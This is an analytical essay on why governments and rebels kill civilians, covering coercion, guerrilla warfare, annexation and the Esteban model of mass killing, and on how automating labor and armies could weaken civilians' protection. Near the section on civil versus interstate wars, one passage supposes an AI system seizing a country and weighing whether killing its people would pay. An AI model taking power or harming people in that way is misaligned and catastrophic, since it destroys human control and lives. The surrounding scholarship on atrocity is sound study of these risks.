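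Russian strikes on Ukraine's energy system punish civilians, but they also have military effects. They can stop arms factories, and Ukraine has to use air defense missiles around its cities that it could have used at the front. The best evidence on whether the strikes coerce Ukraine is that it was still fighting in July 2026, after nearly four years of attacks on its grid, and Russia had not yet obtained the concessions it wanted. But nobody knows what Ukraine would have accepted without the strikes.

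Strikes on energy sites did play a part in one small bargain. In March 2025, with American mediation, Russia and Ukraine agreed to stop them for 30 days. Both had something to gain from a pause, since Ukraine was by then regularly attacking Russian refineries. Neither gave up territory or any other major war aim, and each soon accused the other of breaking the deal.

### Why attackers keep trying

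Pape argued that leaders turn to coercion because it looks quick and easy, and that they tend to overestimate their chances. They also forget earlier failures. In August 1990, advocates of strategic bombing successfully lobbied for strikes on Iraqi power plants, partly because American defense officials did not remember that similar attacks had failed in Korea and Vietnam.

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes argues that states target civilians out of desperation, when a long war of attrition has brought heavy losses and they want to win while losing fewer of their own people. A state whose army is stuck in trenches might try a blockade even if it thinks the chance of success is small, because its other choice is another failed offensive.

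An attack can be rational even when it is unlikely to succeed. If an attacker values a concession at 100 points and the resources used in a month of raids at 5, the raids are worth trying whenever the chance of success is above 5 percent. That calculation leaves out the harm to the victims, which the attacker may not care about, and the risk of drawing new enemies into the war. Germany's submarine campaign of 1917 failed to starve Britain and helped to bring in the United States.

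### When the ruler no longer needs workers

In the earlier example, each thousand deaths cost the ruler 2 points in production, 1 in political support and 1 because he cared about the victims. If machines do all the work, the production loss disappears. If he also no longer needs anyone's consent, only his concern remains. Suppose he is sure that the raids will come if he refuses and will stop if he concedes. To obtain a province worth 100 points, the attacker must then threaten the following number of deaths:

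| What the ruler still loses | Points per thousand deaths | Deaths the attacker must threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Production, political support and people he cares about | 4 | More than 25,000 |
| Political support and people he cares about | 2 | More than 50,000 |
| People he cares about | 1 | More than 100,000 |
| Nothing | 0 | No number is enough |

An attacker that can kill at most 40,000 people can make a useful threat only in the first row. If it can kill many more, automation may lead it to threaten 110,000 people where 30,000 would once have been enough. People are safe from this kind of coercion only if the attacker cannot make a large enough threat or thinks the drawbacks of making one are too great.

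The example probably exaggerates the change. Bombing workers cut German production only modestly, and Horowitz and Reiter found no sign that elected governments gave in more easily than others. If hurting civilians never did much to reduce production or put political pressure on governments, losing those effects would make little difference. Punishment would still usually fail, but would occasionally work on leaders who cared a great deal about their people.

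Political pressure would survive wherever the government still held elections, because voters without jobs could back a party that promised to concede.

Denial would still work against machines, so an attacker that accepts Pape's argument would have less reason than before to attack people. But some attackers will be unable to break an automated defense, and they might turn on the population in frustration, as states have done in long wars of attrition. If their own forces were machines, though, they would lack one of the motives Downes describes, which is to save their soldiers' lives.

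An automated army fighting an insurgency might have less reason to avoid harming civilians. Soldiers in Iraq relied on civilians for tips, and they got fewer tips when they killed civilians. An occupier that could find rebels with drones and sensors might not care about losing tips. Zhukov's argument about foreign support and resource income would then apply to machines too, because they would also let an army survive without local cooperation.

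## Why governments and rebels kill civilians on purpose

Villagers in Chechnya and South Vietnam could be in danger because of what they did for rebels, whether or not their deaths would make any government concede. From about 2004, several political scientists argued that leaders often choose mass killing because they think it will help them win. Many earlier writers had blamed massacres in wars like these on old hatreds, or on a collapse of order that left soldiers out of control.

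### Killing the rebels' supporters

Guerrillas avoid open battle. They attack in small groups and then hide among local people, who may also give them food, recruits and warnings of army patrols. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the people to the water they swim in. A government that can't catch the guerrillas may try to remove their cover and support by killing villagers, burning their crops or driving them out.

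Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004), in *Draining the Sea*, tested this idea on 147 wars fought between 1945 and 2000. They defined a mass killing as an attacker intentionally killing at least 50,000 noncombatants within five years. Mass killing was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and among guerrilla wars it was much more likely where the rebels had strong local support or seriously threatened the government. Hatred alone does not explain this pattern well, because a government motivated only by hatred of the villagers could have killed them while the rebels were weak. *Does Warfare Matter*, which sorts civil wars by how the two sides fought, also finds more harm to civilians in guerrilla wars than in other civil wars.

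Part of the link between local support for rebels and mass killing may exist because survivors of army massacres turn to the rebels for protection. Support and killing would then go together even if the army had not chosen its victims for helping rebels. *Civilized Barbarism* adds that Valentino and his coauthors analyzed colonial wars together with other wars, although colonial armies may have had different reasons for attacking civilians.

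Guatemala is one of the clearer cases. Between 1981 and 1983, its army tried to destroy leftist guerrillas who had built support in Maya villages in the highlands. A UN-sponsored truth commission found that the army had razed 70 to 90 percent of the villages in the Ixil region. Soldiers also burned crops and slaughtered livestock, perhaps to leave the guerrillas nothing to live on.

### Desperation and annexation

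In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Alexander Downes identifies two causes of attacks on civilians in wars between states from 1816 to 2003: desperation in long wars of attrition and the wish to annex land. People who remain on conquered land may attack the invader's supply lines during the war and rebel after it, so the invader tries to get rid of them. A few massacres can be enough to make the rest flee. In the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913, armies burned villages and drove out people of other nationalities from territory their governments meant to keep.

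Both causes remained important after Downes accounted for other features of the wars. In *Targeting Civilians in War*, he adds that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when desperate. He thinks the United States refrained from doing so in Iraq in 1991 and 2003 partly because it was winning quickly against a much weaker army. If that is right, we can infer little from its restraint in those wars about how it would behave in a long war against an equal.

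Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, reached similar results for wars between states from 1900 to 2003. States killed more civilians when they fought a war of attrition, fought guerrillas or pursued expansive aims such as conquest. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not intentionally kill fewer civilians than states that had not. Ethnic or religious differences between the two sides did not explain the killing either.

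Conquerors who want to annex land do not always murder its inhabitants. Some have wanted them as taxpayers, and others have regarded them as lost members of their own nation. The annexation argument best explains such killing where the conqueror expects the inhabitants to stay hostile and has settlers ready to replace them.

### Who knows which villagers help the rebels

Comparisons of whole wars can't explain why soldiers burn one village and spare the next. Stathis Kalyvas offered an explanation in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006). He distinguishes selective violence, which punishes people for what they have done, from indiscriminate violence, which punishes them for where they live or what group they belong to.

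Selective violence is much better at changing behavior than indiscriminate violence. Suppose the army kills 20 percent of villagers who feed the rebels and 2 percent of those who don't. A villager who stops feeding the rebels cuts her risk of death by 18 percentage points. If the army shells the village at random instead, she might face an 11 percent risk whether or not she feeds the rebels, and she may be safer if she joins them in the forest.

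But an army needs names to kill selectively, and it usually gets them from the neighbors. Neighbors inform only when they feel safe from revenge, which depends on who controls the village. Kalyvas therefore predicts a different kind of killing in each zone:

| Who controls the area | Selective killing | Indiscriminate killing |
|---|---|---|
| Government, completely | Little | By rebels |
| Government, mostly | By government | By rebels |
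| Both sides equally | Little | Little |
| Rebels, mostly | By rebels | By government |
| Rebels, completely | Little | By government |

The middle row shows that, surprisingly, killing does not peak where two armies compete on equal terms, because nobody there dares to inform on a neighbor whose friends could come back the next night. Where one side has complete control, it has few disloyal people left to kill.

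Kalyvas tested this theory against killings in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil war of the 1940s. He used interviews and court records to reconstruct who controlled each village and who died there. Most of the killing fitted his predictions, and he looked for other causes, such as private feuds, in the exceptions. He also found savage killing in places where people shared a religion and language, while some divided places had none. The test covered only one region of one country, but the predictions were specific enough that the evidence could have contradicted them.

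Indiscriminate killing is harder to explain if it drives people to the enemy. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, Kalyvas argues that armies resort to it mainly because it takes far fewer resources than finding out who is guilty. *Killing Civilians in Civil War* questions whether so many governments could be making a mistake, and discusses the possibility that such killing sometimes works by separating rebels from civilians.

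A weak army may also kill indiscriminately because it can't control its soldiers. But Chae, in *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, argues that a stronger army is not always safer for civilians. It can pick out rebels more accurately, but it can also kill more civilians if the government wants them dead.

### A test on 136 conflicts

Zhukov has recently tested the importance of selectivity on a larger scale, using monthly records of violence by district for 136 periods of conflict in 50 countries. He asked whether a government was more likely to remain the only side using violence in districts where more of its attacks hit rebels rather than civilians. The government was clearly more likely to do so in 53 of the 136 periods and clearly less likely in none.

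Zhukov also used Soviet secret police files on the campaign against Ukrainian insurgents from 1944 to 1950. He divided districts into fifths by how selective Soviet violence was. For each fifth, he estimated the probability that a month in which only Soviet forces used violence would be followed by another such month, and subtracted the same probability for the insurgents. The difference was 0.14 in the least selective fifth and 0.25 in the most selective. Even in the least selective fifth, where over 93 percent of Soviet violence was against civilians, Soviet forces were better able than the insurgents to sustain their violence. Zhukov attributes this to the resources Soviet forces received from elsewhere.

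Zhukov's results support Kalyvas only indirectly. The measure counts attacks on rebels as well as on civilians, so it shows which side could sustain its violence, and a high score is possible even with few civilian deaths. Zhukov also acknowledges that better units might both aim more accurately and hold out longer. He criticizes *Variants of Violence* (2025), by Dominic Rohner, Oliver Vanden Eynde and Emma Verhille, for treating civilians as a passive supply of labor. In Zhukov's model, civilians choose whom to help, so it matters whether punishment falls on the right people.

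### Ideology, dehumanization and military habit

Strategic explanations do not settle how leaders decide who the enemy is. In Guatemala, 83 percent of the victims whom the truth commission fully identified were Maya, and the commission concluded that racism helped explain the brutality. The army had a military reason to attack villages that fed guerrillas, but racism made it easier to treat every Maya villager as a guerrilla.

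Scott Straus makes the best case for ideology that I would put against the strategic school's statistics, in *Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015).

Straus compared African countries whose leaders faced similar crises. Rwanda's government answered a rebel invasion with genocide in 1994, while Ivory Coast's civil wars after 2002 never led to one. He attributes part of the difference to the founding stories that leaders had told about each state. Rwanda's rulers had long claimed that the country belonged to the Hutu majority, whereas Ivory Coast's first president had preached dialogue between its peoples. Straus compared only a few countries, so other differences between them could also explain the result.

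Dehumanization, or seeing victims as less than human, may matter more for leaders than for the people who do the killing. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen who shot at least 38,000 Jews. Before the first massacre, their commander offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted. Browning attributed the men's participation mainly to conformity and deference to authority, though they had also lived through years of Nazi propaganda. His evidence explains why the men obeyed, but not why Nazi leaders in Berlin wanted to kill Jews.

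Armies also kill civilians out of habit. In *Absolute Destruction* (2005), Isabel Hull argues that the German army's fixation on total victory helped turn its 1904 war against the Herero, in what is now Namibia, into extermination. When the Herero escaped a planned battle of annihilation, General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and ordered his men to shoot any who came back. The colony's governor had objected that the settlers needed the Herero as laborers, but this need did not protect them, at least until Berlin overruled Trotha and sent survivors to forced labor camps, where many died.

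The finding that ethnic and religious differences don't predict killing in wars between states is evidence against simple theories of hatred, but it is weaker evidence against ideology as a cause, because ideology can turn people of the same nation into enemies, as it did in Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge. A better test of ideology's role is whether leaders keep killing when it hurts their own war effort. In November 1943, with Germany short of workers, the SS shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners near Lublin, many of them forced laborers. Heinrich Himmler's motive was partly security, since he feared more uprisings like the one at the Sobibor death camp, but the prisoners were dangerous mainly because Germany was murdering them.

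Strategy therefore seems to explain when and where killing happens in guerrilla wars better than ideology does. Ideology better explains leaders' choice of which group to single out, and why they sometimes kill people they could have used.

### When rebels do not live off villagers

Killing civilians who support guerrillas makes military sense only if the guerrillas depend on them. A rebel force of drones needs no food or recruits, so burning a village's crops would not weaken it. An army fighting it would instead target charging points, spare parts and communications. Villagers could still be in danger if they hid drones in their barns or charged them at home, but the rebels would need far fewer helpers. If the drones looked like delivery robots, the army might destroy delivery robots too and unintentionally cut off the village's food.

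The motive would survive in full if only the government had automated, because human rebels would still depend on their neighbors.

Automation could also make Kalyvas's middle zone more dangerous. Villagers there are fairly safe because nobody will give either army their names. Armies could get the names from cameras and phone records instead, so selective killing might spread to places where it used to be impossible. But it would serve no purpose if villagers had nothing left to offer the other side.

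A conqueror may want to annex land for settlers, mines or solar farms even if its inhabitants are useful to no one. Robots that could easily put down a revolt would weaken one of the reasons Downes gives for removing people, but would also make removal easier.

Whether desperation would still lead factions to attack civilians is less clear. Suppose a faction that is losing a war between machines has 100 missiles left. It could fire them at power stations, which would stop the enemy from building 500 drones, or at a city whose residents do no war work, which would not reduce drone production at all. Attacking the city is the better choice only if it makes the enemy offer terms or pull more than 500 drones back from the front to protect the residents. If the enemy did not care about the residents, a rational faction would fire at the power stations, but leaders facing defeat may also want revenge.

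Leaders who hate a group may kill its members even when doing so brings no military advantage. The Nazi leadership needed thousands of men like the policemen Browning studied to carry out its orders. An obedient automated army would remove that practical difficulty, because its leader would not have to persuade or pressure anyone to shoot.

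## Killing when the victims' labor is not needed: the 2015 model and its evidence

The colonial governor who wanted the Herero spared was making an economic argument, since killing them would mean losing their labor. Esteban and colleagues built a similar argument into the mathematical model they published in 2015. In the model, a ruling group decides whether to share the country's income with a weaker group or kill its members. The weaker group's labor is much of what protects it, so the model gives an unusually direct prediction of what happens when that labor loses its value.

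### The ruler's choice

Two groups live in one country, a ruling majority and a minority that might rebel. The model uses these quantities:

- N is the total population, Nj the number of people in the ruling group and Ni the number in the minority.
- b is what each person produces in a year, so the whole population produces bN.
- R is yearly income that takes little labor to produce, such as oil revenue.
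- d is the damage a civil war would do, counted once.
- z is the discount factor. If z is 0.9, income next year is worth 90 percent as much as the same income now.

In the model, each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the population. The ruler can avoid war by paying the minority enough to keep it from rebelling. The ruler can also wipe the minority out, which ends the payments but loses the minority's labor.

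1. Suppose the ruler kills the minority at the end of this year. It saves the payment this year and in every later year, and loses the minority's output, bNi, from next year on. Averaged over all years, with this year given a weight of 1 − z and the whole future a weight of z, the loss is z·b·Ni a year. Killing therefore pays if the yearly payment is larger than z·b·Ni.
2. The payment has to match what the minority could expect from rebelling. Suppose both sides expect the winner to exterminate the loser. The rebels win with probability Ni/N. They then get R + bN − d this year and R + bNi in each later year, so rebellion is worth (Ni/N) × [(1 − z)(R + bN − d) + z(R + bNi)] a year.
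3. Peace holds if the amount in step 2 is below the amount in step 1. Rearranging gives the condition

R < (d − bN)(1 − z) + z·b·Nj

If a country has 100 people, 60 of them in the ruling group, and each person produces 1 a year, then with d = 50 and z = 0.9 the right-hand side is (50 − 100) × 0.1 + 0.9 × 60, or 49. When R is 49, the ruler must pay the minority 36 a year to prevent a revolt, and killing the minority would also cost the ruler 36 a year. With any more oil, the ruler does better by killing the minority than by paying it.

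If people produce nothing, b is 0 and the threshold falls to 5. The ruler then loses nothing by killing the minority, so it keeps the peace only if that requires giving up nothing. This happens when the minority has no reason to rebel because the country's income is worth no more than the damage a war would do. An income of 5 a year forever is worth 50 today, which equals that damage.

### Automation raises R as well

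Lowering b to zero while holding R fixed understates the problem. When robots take over a job, its output becomes income that needs no labor, which is R in the model. An earlier version of the paper, from 2010, supports this reading, because in it Esteban and colleagues use resource income to stand for all public revenue that needs little labor.

Suppose the country's total income stays at 120 while machines gradually take over the work. At first people produce 100 and oil brings in the other 20, so R is well below the threshold of 49. Once machines have taken over a fifth of the work, R has doubled to 40 and the threshold has fallen to 40.2. Peace fails just after that, when people are still doing nearly four-fifths of their old work. The exact point depends on invented numbers, but R rises and the threshold falls in any country where machines replace workers and the ruler controls the income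 from the machines.

A more destructive war would raise the threshold again. With full automation, R would be 120, and the condition would become 120 < 0.1 × d. Fear of war would then keep the peace only if war would destroy more than 1,200, or ten years of the country's income. A nuclear war might do that.

### A guaranteed share

The minority may also have a right to part of the country's income, whether or not it could win a war. A constitution or a peace agreement might guarantee each member some fraction of an equal share, or foreign governments might insist on it. If the guaranteed amount is larger than the payment needed to prevent a revolt, the ruler has to pay the guaranteed amount.

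An equal share for the minority would be Ni/N of the total income, bN + R. Killing still loses the ruler z·b·Ni a year. Peace therefore requires the guaranteed fraction to be below

z·b·N / (bN + R)

In the example, an equal share of 120 for 40 people is 48. When people still do all their old work, the ruler will tolerate a guarantee of up to 36, which is 75 percent of an equal share. As machines take over, the tolerable guarantee shrinks:

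| Output per person (b) | Income without labor (R) | Peace requires R below | Largest guarantee the ruler tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 49 | 75 percent of an equal share |
| 0.8 | 40 | 40.2 | 60 percent |
| 0.5 | 70 | 27 | 37.5 percent |
| 0 | 120 | 5 | None |

In the bottom row, any guarantee at all makes the minority more valuable dead than alive. A promise meant to protect people becomes the reason to kill them, provided that the ruler can't simply break the promise. (If it could, it would stop paying and have no need to kill anyone.)

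The 2010 version also explains why killers in the model tend to kill either nobody or as many as they can. Suppose a winning group of 60 taxes everyone's output of 1 at 50 percent, collects another 50 from oil, and must give each of the 40 losers 60 percent of an equal per-person share of government revenue. With no killing, the winners have 106 in total. Killing 5 losers leaves the winners slightly worse off, because they lose more in taxes than they save in payments. Killing 10 breaks even, and killing all 40 gives them 110. Outside powers that could reliably stop the killing before the tenth death would therefore prevent it altogether.

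That protection disappears if all the revenue comes from machines. With the same total revenue and the same guarantee, the winners gain from the first death, so they would kill up to whatever limit outsiders set. Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2016), in *Incentives and Constraints for Mass Killings*, warn that nobody can judge a threat of intervention or a minimum standard for minorities without considering the country's economy. An intervention force that deterred massacres in a farming country might only limit their size in an automated one.

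### When machines decide who wins

The 2015 condition fits automated war badly in one respect, because it makes victory depend on the size of each group, so every death in the minority reduces the chance of a successful revolt. That was a reasonable simplification for wars between men with rifles. But in a war fought with robots, 60 people with many robots would defeat 40 people with none, and would also defeat 400.

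If the ruler owns every robot, the minority can't threaten a revolt, so the ruler doesn't have to buy it off and would gain nothing by killing its members. If the minority owns a third of the robots, it could threaten the ruler, but the ruler would remove that threat by destroying the robots. Killing their owners would help only if the robots needed people to direct or repair them.

The guaranteed share is then the only motive for killing left in the model. The 2010 version is closer to this situation, because victory in it depends on how much each side spends on fighting, and the winner kills only to reduce the losers' claim on public money. But part of that claim exists because the winner fears that the losers might rebel again, and they would be harder to beat if there were more of them. Automation would weaken this part of the claim, though any part that rests on law, elections or foreign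 pressure could survive.

The two versions also differ on the effect of a larger ruling group. In the 2015 condition, raising the ruling group from 60 to 80 people lifts the threshold from 49 to 67, which makes peace easier. In the 2010 version, larger groups have a stronger incentive to kill. The effects of labor and resource income are the same in both versions, so they are safer to rely on than the effect of group size.

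A second weakness is that the model counts only the victims' lost output as a cost of killing. In a footnote to the 2010 version, Esteban and colleagues write that adding other costs would not change their qualitative results. That is reasonable while people work, because killing them already has a cost. When b is 0, killing has no cost in the model, so adding even a small one could change the ruler's decision.

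Real killers risk retaliation, sanctions and resistance from their own side. Suppose the fully automated country guarantees its minority half of an equal share, or 24 a year. Ending that payment permanently is worth 240 to the ruler, or two years of the country's entire income. The ruler would spare the minority if it expected to lose more than that by killing them. It might well expect such a loss if a powerful neighbor had promised to intervene, but might not if it had nobody to fear.

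In the model, killing and expulsion are also equivalent, because either one reduces the number of people with a claim. The ruler would be equally satisfied if the minority left the country and lost its claim by leaving, so the model does not specifically predict extermination.

### Countries with oil and diamonds

Esteban and colleagues tested their predictions with data on countries and on individual ethnic groups. Both sets of regressions supported the prediction that oil, gas and diamonds make mass killing more likely. The ethnic-group analysis is more useful here because a ruler decides which group to attack as well as whether to attack, and country averages don't show which group was chosen.

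They also revisited the common finding that autocracies commit more mass killings than democracies. In the 2010 version, this difference disappeared once they accounted for the tendency of killing in one year to raise the risk of killing in the next, and for some differences between countries that earlier studies had left out. If that is right, democracies may have a lower risk because of other traits, such as richer economies.

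The model's leading example is Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling civilians in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000, and about 1.8 million of some 6.5 million people had to leave their homes. The model fits the conditions in Sudan, where oil income was growing, people produced little, and peace agreements elsewhere in the country had raised the prospect of elections. But Darfur also had a rebellion with local support, so the older theory that armies kill villagers to defeat guerrillas would predict mass killing there too.

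One reason to be careful about applying these results to automation is that countries where labor produces little have so far been poor. Their governments are often weak, and hunger and disease multiply the deaths that violence causes. An automated country would need little labor because it had become rich, and the regressions include hardly any countries like that.

The second is that the evidence on income is mixed even among existing countries. Some earlier studies that Esteban and colleagues review find fewer mass killings in richer countries, as the model predicts. But William Easterly, Roberta Gatti and Sergio Kurlat found in 2006 that the risk was highest at middle incomes. If low productivity were the main cause, the risk should have been highest in the poorest countries.

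Some oil states also fit the model poorly. Bahrain's government has long drawn most of its revenue from oil, and its Sunni ruling family governs a largely Shia population. When protesters demanded a greater share of power in 2011, the government and its Gulf allies crushed the protests. Dozens of people died, far fewer than in the mass killings the model is about. Most rulers with oil money have bought off or policed the people whose labor they don't need instead of killing them. That may be because killing has drawbacks the model leaves out, or because rulers have some reluctance to commit mass murder even when it would benefit them.

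### Civil wars and wars between states

According to the 2010 version, mass killing occurred in 50 of 152 civil wars and in none of 23 wars between states from 1960 to 2000. If wars between states had carried the same risk as civil wars, the probability of no mass killing in any of the 23 would have been about 1 in 10,000.

Esteban and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the winner has to share a budget with the loser. The two sides in a civil war usually go on living under one government, with one budget, after the fighting stops, and a smaller minority can claim less of that budget. After a war between states, the loser keeps its own budget, so killing its citizens doesn't give the winner's citizens a larger share of anything.

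There are other possible explanations. Wars between states in those decades were often short and fought between regular armies, whereas many civil wars were guerrilla wars, which the previous section's evidence links strongly to mass killing. The count can't separate the effect of a shared budget from that of guerrilla fighting, because they so often occur together. Starting in 1960 also affects the comparison, because it leaves out the Korean War, which had much in common with a civil war and is the only war between states in recent decades that the underlying data record as having a mass killing. It also leaves out the Second World War, in which Germany murdered millions of Soviet civilians.

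In that last case, Germany was fighting to annex and settle much of the land it invaded. This suggests that the distinction should depend less on borders at the start of a war than on whether the winner expects to share land, income or power with the losers afterwards.

By this standard, a war between two factions, each with its own territory, robots and power supply, would resemble a war between states. Either side could defeat the other's machines and withdraw, and people on the losing side would have no claim on the winner. The war would resemble a civil war if both factions lived in one country where people received payments from the same machines. The winner would then have to keep paying the losers or find a way to stop paying them.

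An AI system that seized a country for itself would be in something like the second position if the country's laws still entitled people to its output. That entitlement would give the system a motive to kill only if someone could enforce it. Otherwise the system could ignore the claim, just as a ruler who can break a promise has no need to kill the people he made it to.

### Rebels with money from elsewhere

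Some armed groups already operate without much help from local people. In *Inside Rebellion* (2007), Jeremy Weinstein compared such groups with others that depended on civilians. Uganda's National Resistance Army, which began with little money and relied on villagers for food and shelter, mostly treated them with restraint. RENAMO, a rebel group in Mozambique that Rhodesia and then South Africa supplied, became notorious for mutilating and killing civilians. In Peru, Weinstein found that the branch of the Shining Path that funded itself through the coca trade abused civilians more than the movement's national organization did.

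Weinstein's explanation depends heavily on who joins an armed group. A group that can pay attracts people who join for the money, and its leaders struggle to discipline them. A poor group can offer only promises, so it attracts people who believe in the cause and are willing to wait. A robot army would not need villagers to feed it, which removes a reason for restraint, but it would also have no looters in its ranks. An army of obedient machines without orders to harm civilians may therefore be less brutal than RENAMO was.

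Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014), in *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, agree that foreign money gives rebels less reason to win over civilians, but argue that its effect also depends on the sponsor's interests. Reed Wood, summarizing their results in *Arming the Opposition*, reports that rebels sponsored by democracies, or by states with strong interests in human rights, are much less likely to attack civilians. Voters, courts and human rights organizations can punish such a sponsor for its clients' abuses. These sponsors may also avoid brutal groups to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

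The American-backed Contras in Nicaragua are an obvious exception. They committed serious abuses, and the Reagan administration secretly kept funding them after Congress banned military aid. Even so, these results are good evidence against the idea that a group will abuse civilians simply because it can do without them. It matters more whether the group depends on anyone who objects to the abuse. A faction that bought its combat robots or computing power from a democracy might have to answer to its supplier in much the same way.

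Governments have carried out nearly all mass killings, so studies of rebel funding are better evidence about beatings, looting and smaller massacres than about extermination.

### Railways in occupied Belarus

The best evidence on a government that depended on outside supplies comes from the German occupation of Belarus between 1941 and 1944. Occupying forces burned thousands of villages in reprisal for attacks by Soviet partisans. The army brought in fuel, ammunition and many other supplies by rail, so it could destroy a village and keep operating. But it also took food, shelter and labor from local people.

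Zhukov (2017), in *External Resources and Indiscriminate Violence*, asked what happened when partisans cut the railways. He matched 7,917 train derailments and nearly 8,000 burned villages to 192 districts and compared the months before and after partisan attacks. The averages for people killed per district were:

| What partisans did that month | Killed in the month before | Killed in the month after |
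|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of attack | 26 | 31 |
| Derailed trains only | 65 | 43 |
| Destroyed garrisons only | 97 | 261 |
| Both | 109 | 297 |

Attacks on German soldiers were followed by far more killing, while attacks on trains alone were followed by less. Some of the drop after train attacks may be a return to normal, because districts where partisans only derailed trains had seen more killing the month before than quiet districts had. Zhukov reports that the effect held in further tests that accounted for how partisans chose their targets and for Nazi racial policy.

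He gives two reasons for the decline. Cutting the railways left the Germans with less fuel and ammunition and tied up troops on guard duty, so they were less able to carry out reprisals. The cuts also meant that they needed local people to repair the tracks, clear forest and lay barbed wire. Both happened at once, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the restraint came from the need for labor.

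Testimony from a German commander does suggest that the need for labor was a reason to spare civilians. In August 1942, after partisans destroyed the railway junction at Slavnoe, German forces were ordered to burn nearby villages along the line from Orsha to Borisov. General Johann-Georg Richert told a war crimes tribunal in Minsk in 1946 that he had objected, partly because "We needed that population to clear the railroad tracks." His superior, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge, agreed and persuaded the high command to drop the plan. The army instead shot 100 people, some of whom had nothing to do with the attack. Richert was on trial and had an incentive to sound moderate, but his reasons were practical enough to be believable.

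His other two reasons were that soldiers would have nowhere to sleep and that survivors would join the partisans. An automated army would not need beds or track workers. It might still have reason to avoid driving people to the partisans, but only if the partisans could use them.

The restraint in Belarus was also very limited. At least 1.6 million civilians died there during the war, even though the Germans were using the country's labor throughout. The need for workers made the occupiers somewhat less murderous, but only in particular places and months.

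Occupiers and other governments fighting abroad generally treat civilians worse than governments fighting at home. In figures Zhukov cites, the median recorded death toll from government killings was 103 inside a government's own territory and 153 where at least some of the killing took place outside it. The averages were 298 and 9,685, so a few enormous massacres account for most of the difference. Since 1945, governments have forcibly resettled people in 47 percent of campaigns against uprisings over foreign occupation and 28 percent of campaigns against domestic uprisings. These patterns fit Zhukov's argument about outside supplies, but foreign armies may also care less about the people around them.

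*On the Logistics of Violence* (Zhukov 2016) extends the argument to 58 low-intensity conflicts. Zhukov expects more violence against civilians where outside supplies are cheap, and less where bad roads or sabotage make them expensive. Automated factories and delivery drones would make supplies cheap even where they have always been expensive. By this reasoning, some remote villages would lose the protection that bad roads gave them.

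Sabotage could still restrain an automated occupier by cutting off power or spare parts for its drones, or by forcing it to use them to guard its supply lines. In Belarus, sabotage worked partly by disrupting supplies and diverting forces to guard duty. It also gave the occupier a reason to spare villagers, because it needed their labor to repair the tracks. That reason would disappear if robots did the repairs.

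## Populations as voters, claimants and sources of legitimacy

The German army in Belarus spared some villages because it wanted the villagers' labor. A population can also matter in a war because of whom it supports. People who do no work can still vote or give a government its claim to rule, and if that is enough to make them targets, automation won't make them safe.

### Spanish towns with close elections

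Spain held a bitterly fought election in February 1936, five months before a military coup started its civil war. The left governed most of Catalonia until Franco's army finished conquering the region in early 1939. Each side executed civilians behind its own lines, where the enemy's army was no immediate threat. *Rivalry and Revenge* (Balcells 2010) compares those executions with the 1936 election results in all 1,062 Catalan municipalities.

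She scored how close each town's vote had been by squaring the gap between the left's and right's vote shares and subtracting the result from 1. A town scores 1 if it split 50–50, 0.64 if it split 80–20, and 0 if it was unanimous. Where a town's score was one standard deviation (0.16) higher, the left executed 25.2 percent more people, and the right later executed 16.7 percent more. Closeness affected how many people died in a town, but not whether anyone did.

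Balcells argues that militias needed residents to name victims and help find them. In a town split 500–500 between the two sides, a few killings could leave the militia's local supporters in charge. In a town split 800–200, they would not change who was in charge, so residents had little to gain from helping and might suffer for it later. They could withhold names or warn the people the militia was looking for.

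Revenge explained more of the killing later in the war. In the most evenly divided towns, the right executed 0.5 people on average where the left had killed at most one, and 6.6 where the left had killed four or more. Balcells found broadly the same link between even political division and killing in Ivory Coast's civil war, according to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Dynamics of Violence in Conventional Civil Wars*.

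Catalonia was not about to hold another election, so the residents were presumably fighting over control of the town rather than a vote count. The militias had their own reasons to target committed opponents, who Balcells writes might enlist with the enemy, encourage production for it or obstruct the army behind the lines. Most of these activities are forms of labor and would matter less in a war between machines, but the residents would still want to run their own town.

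Air raids, by contrast, increased with the enemy's share of the local vote. Bomber crews don't need residents to identify victims. A drone with a list of party members wouldn't either, so automated killing might be heaviest in the enemy's strongholds, and neighbors could no longer protect anyone by keeping quiet.

### Colombian neighborhoods that voted for the left

In 1985, as part of an agreement with the government, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC launched a political party, the Unión Patriótica. The party ran in local elections from 1988. Individual votes were secret, but councillors represented districts, so anyone could work out which neighborhoods had supported the party. Right-wing paramilitaries, who were fighting the guerrillas, used the results to choose where to attack. In the town of Segovia in 1988, they handed out pamphlets telling people to leave or die, attacked blocks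 that displayed the party's colors, and killed 43 people.

Balcells and Steele (2012), in *Warfare, Political Identities, and Displacement in Spain and Colombia*, compared the UP's vote in the 1990s with the number of people who fled each of 1,056 municipalities between 1998 and 2006. Other things being equal, a municipality where the party averaged 8 percent of the vote lost 871 more people than one where it got nothing. They ran a similar test on Catalonia in 1939. A municipality where the left had won 70 percent of the vote lost 40 more people than one where it had won 36 percent. (Colombian municipalities are much larger than Catalan ones, so the two numbers aren't comparable.)

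Some of those people may have fled before anyone tried to drive them out. Catalan towns with many anarchists lost more people, and in some of those towns the anarchists had killed right-wingers and had good reason to fear reprisals. For Colombia, the pamphlets are fairly strong evidence that the paramilitaries wanted people to leave. Expulsion attracted less foreign condemnation than massacre and was easier to deny.

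Steele (2011), in *Electing Displacement*, used voter records and election results from the 1990s to study one Colombian municipality, Apartadó. In the city, residents of neighborhoods that had supported the UP were more likely to leave. In the hills outside, the communities that had supported it were the least likely to leave, although the paramilitaries tried to expel them too. Steele argues that this was because the rural communities managed to stay together. Each family's risk is lower when everyone stays, but each family that leaves makes it harder for the rest to stay.

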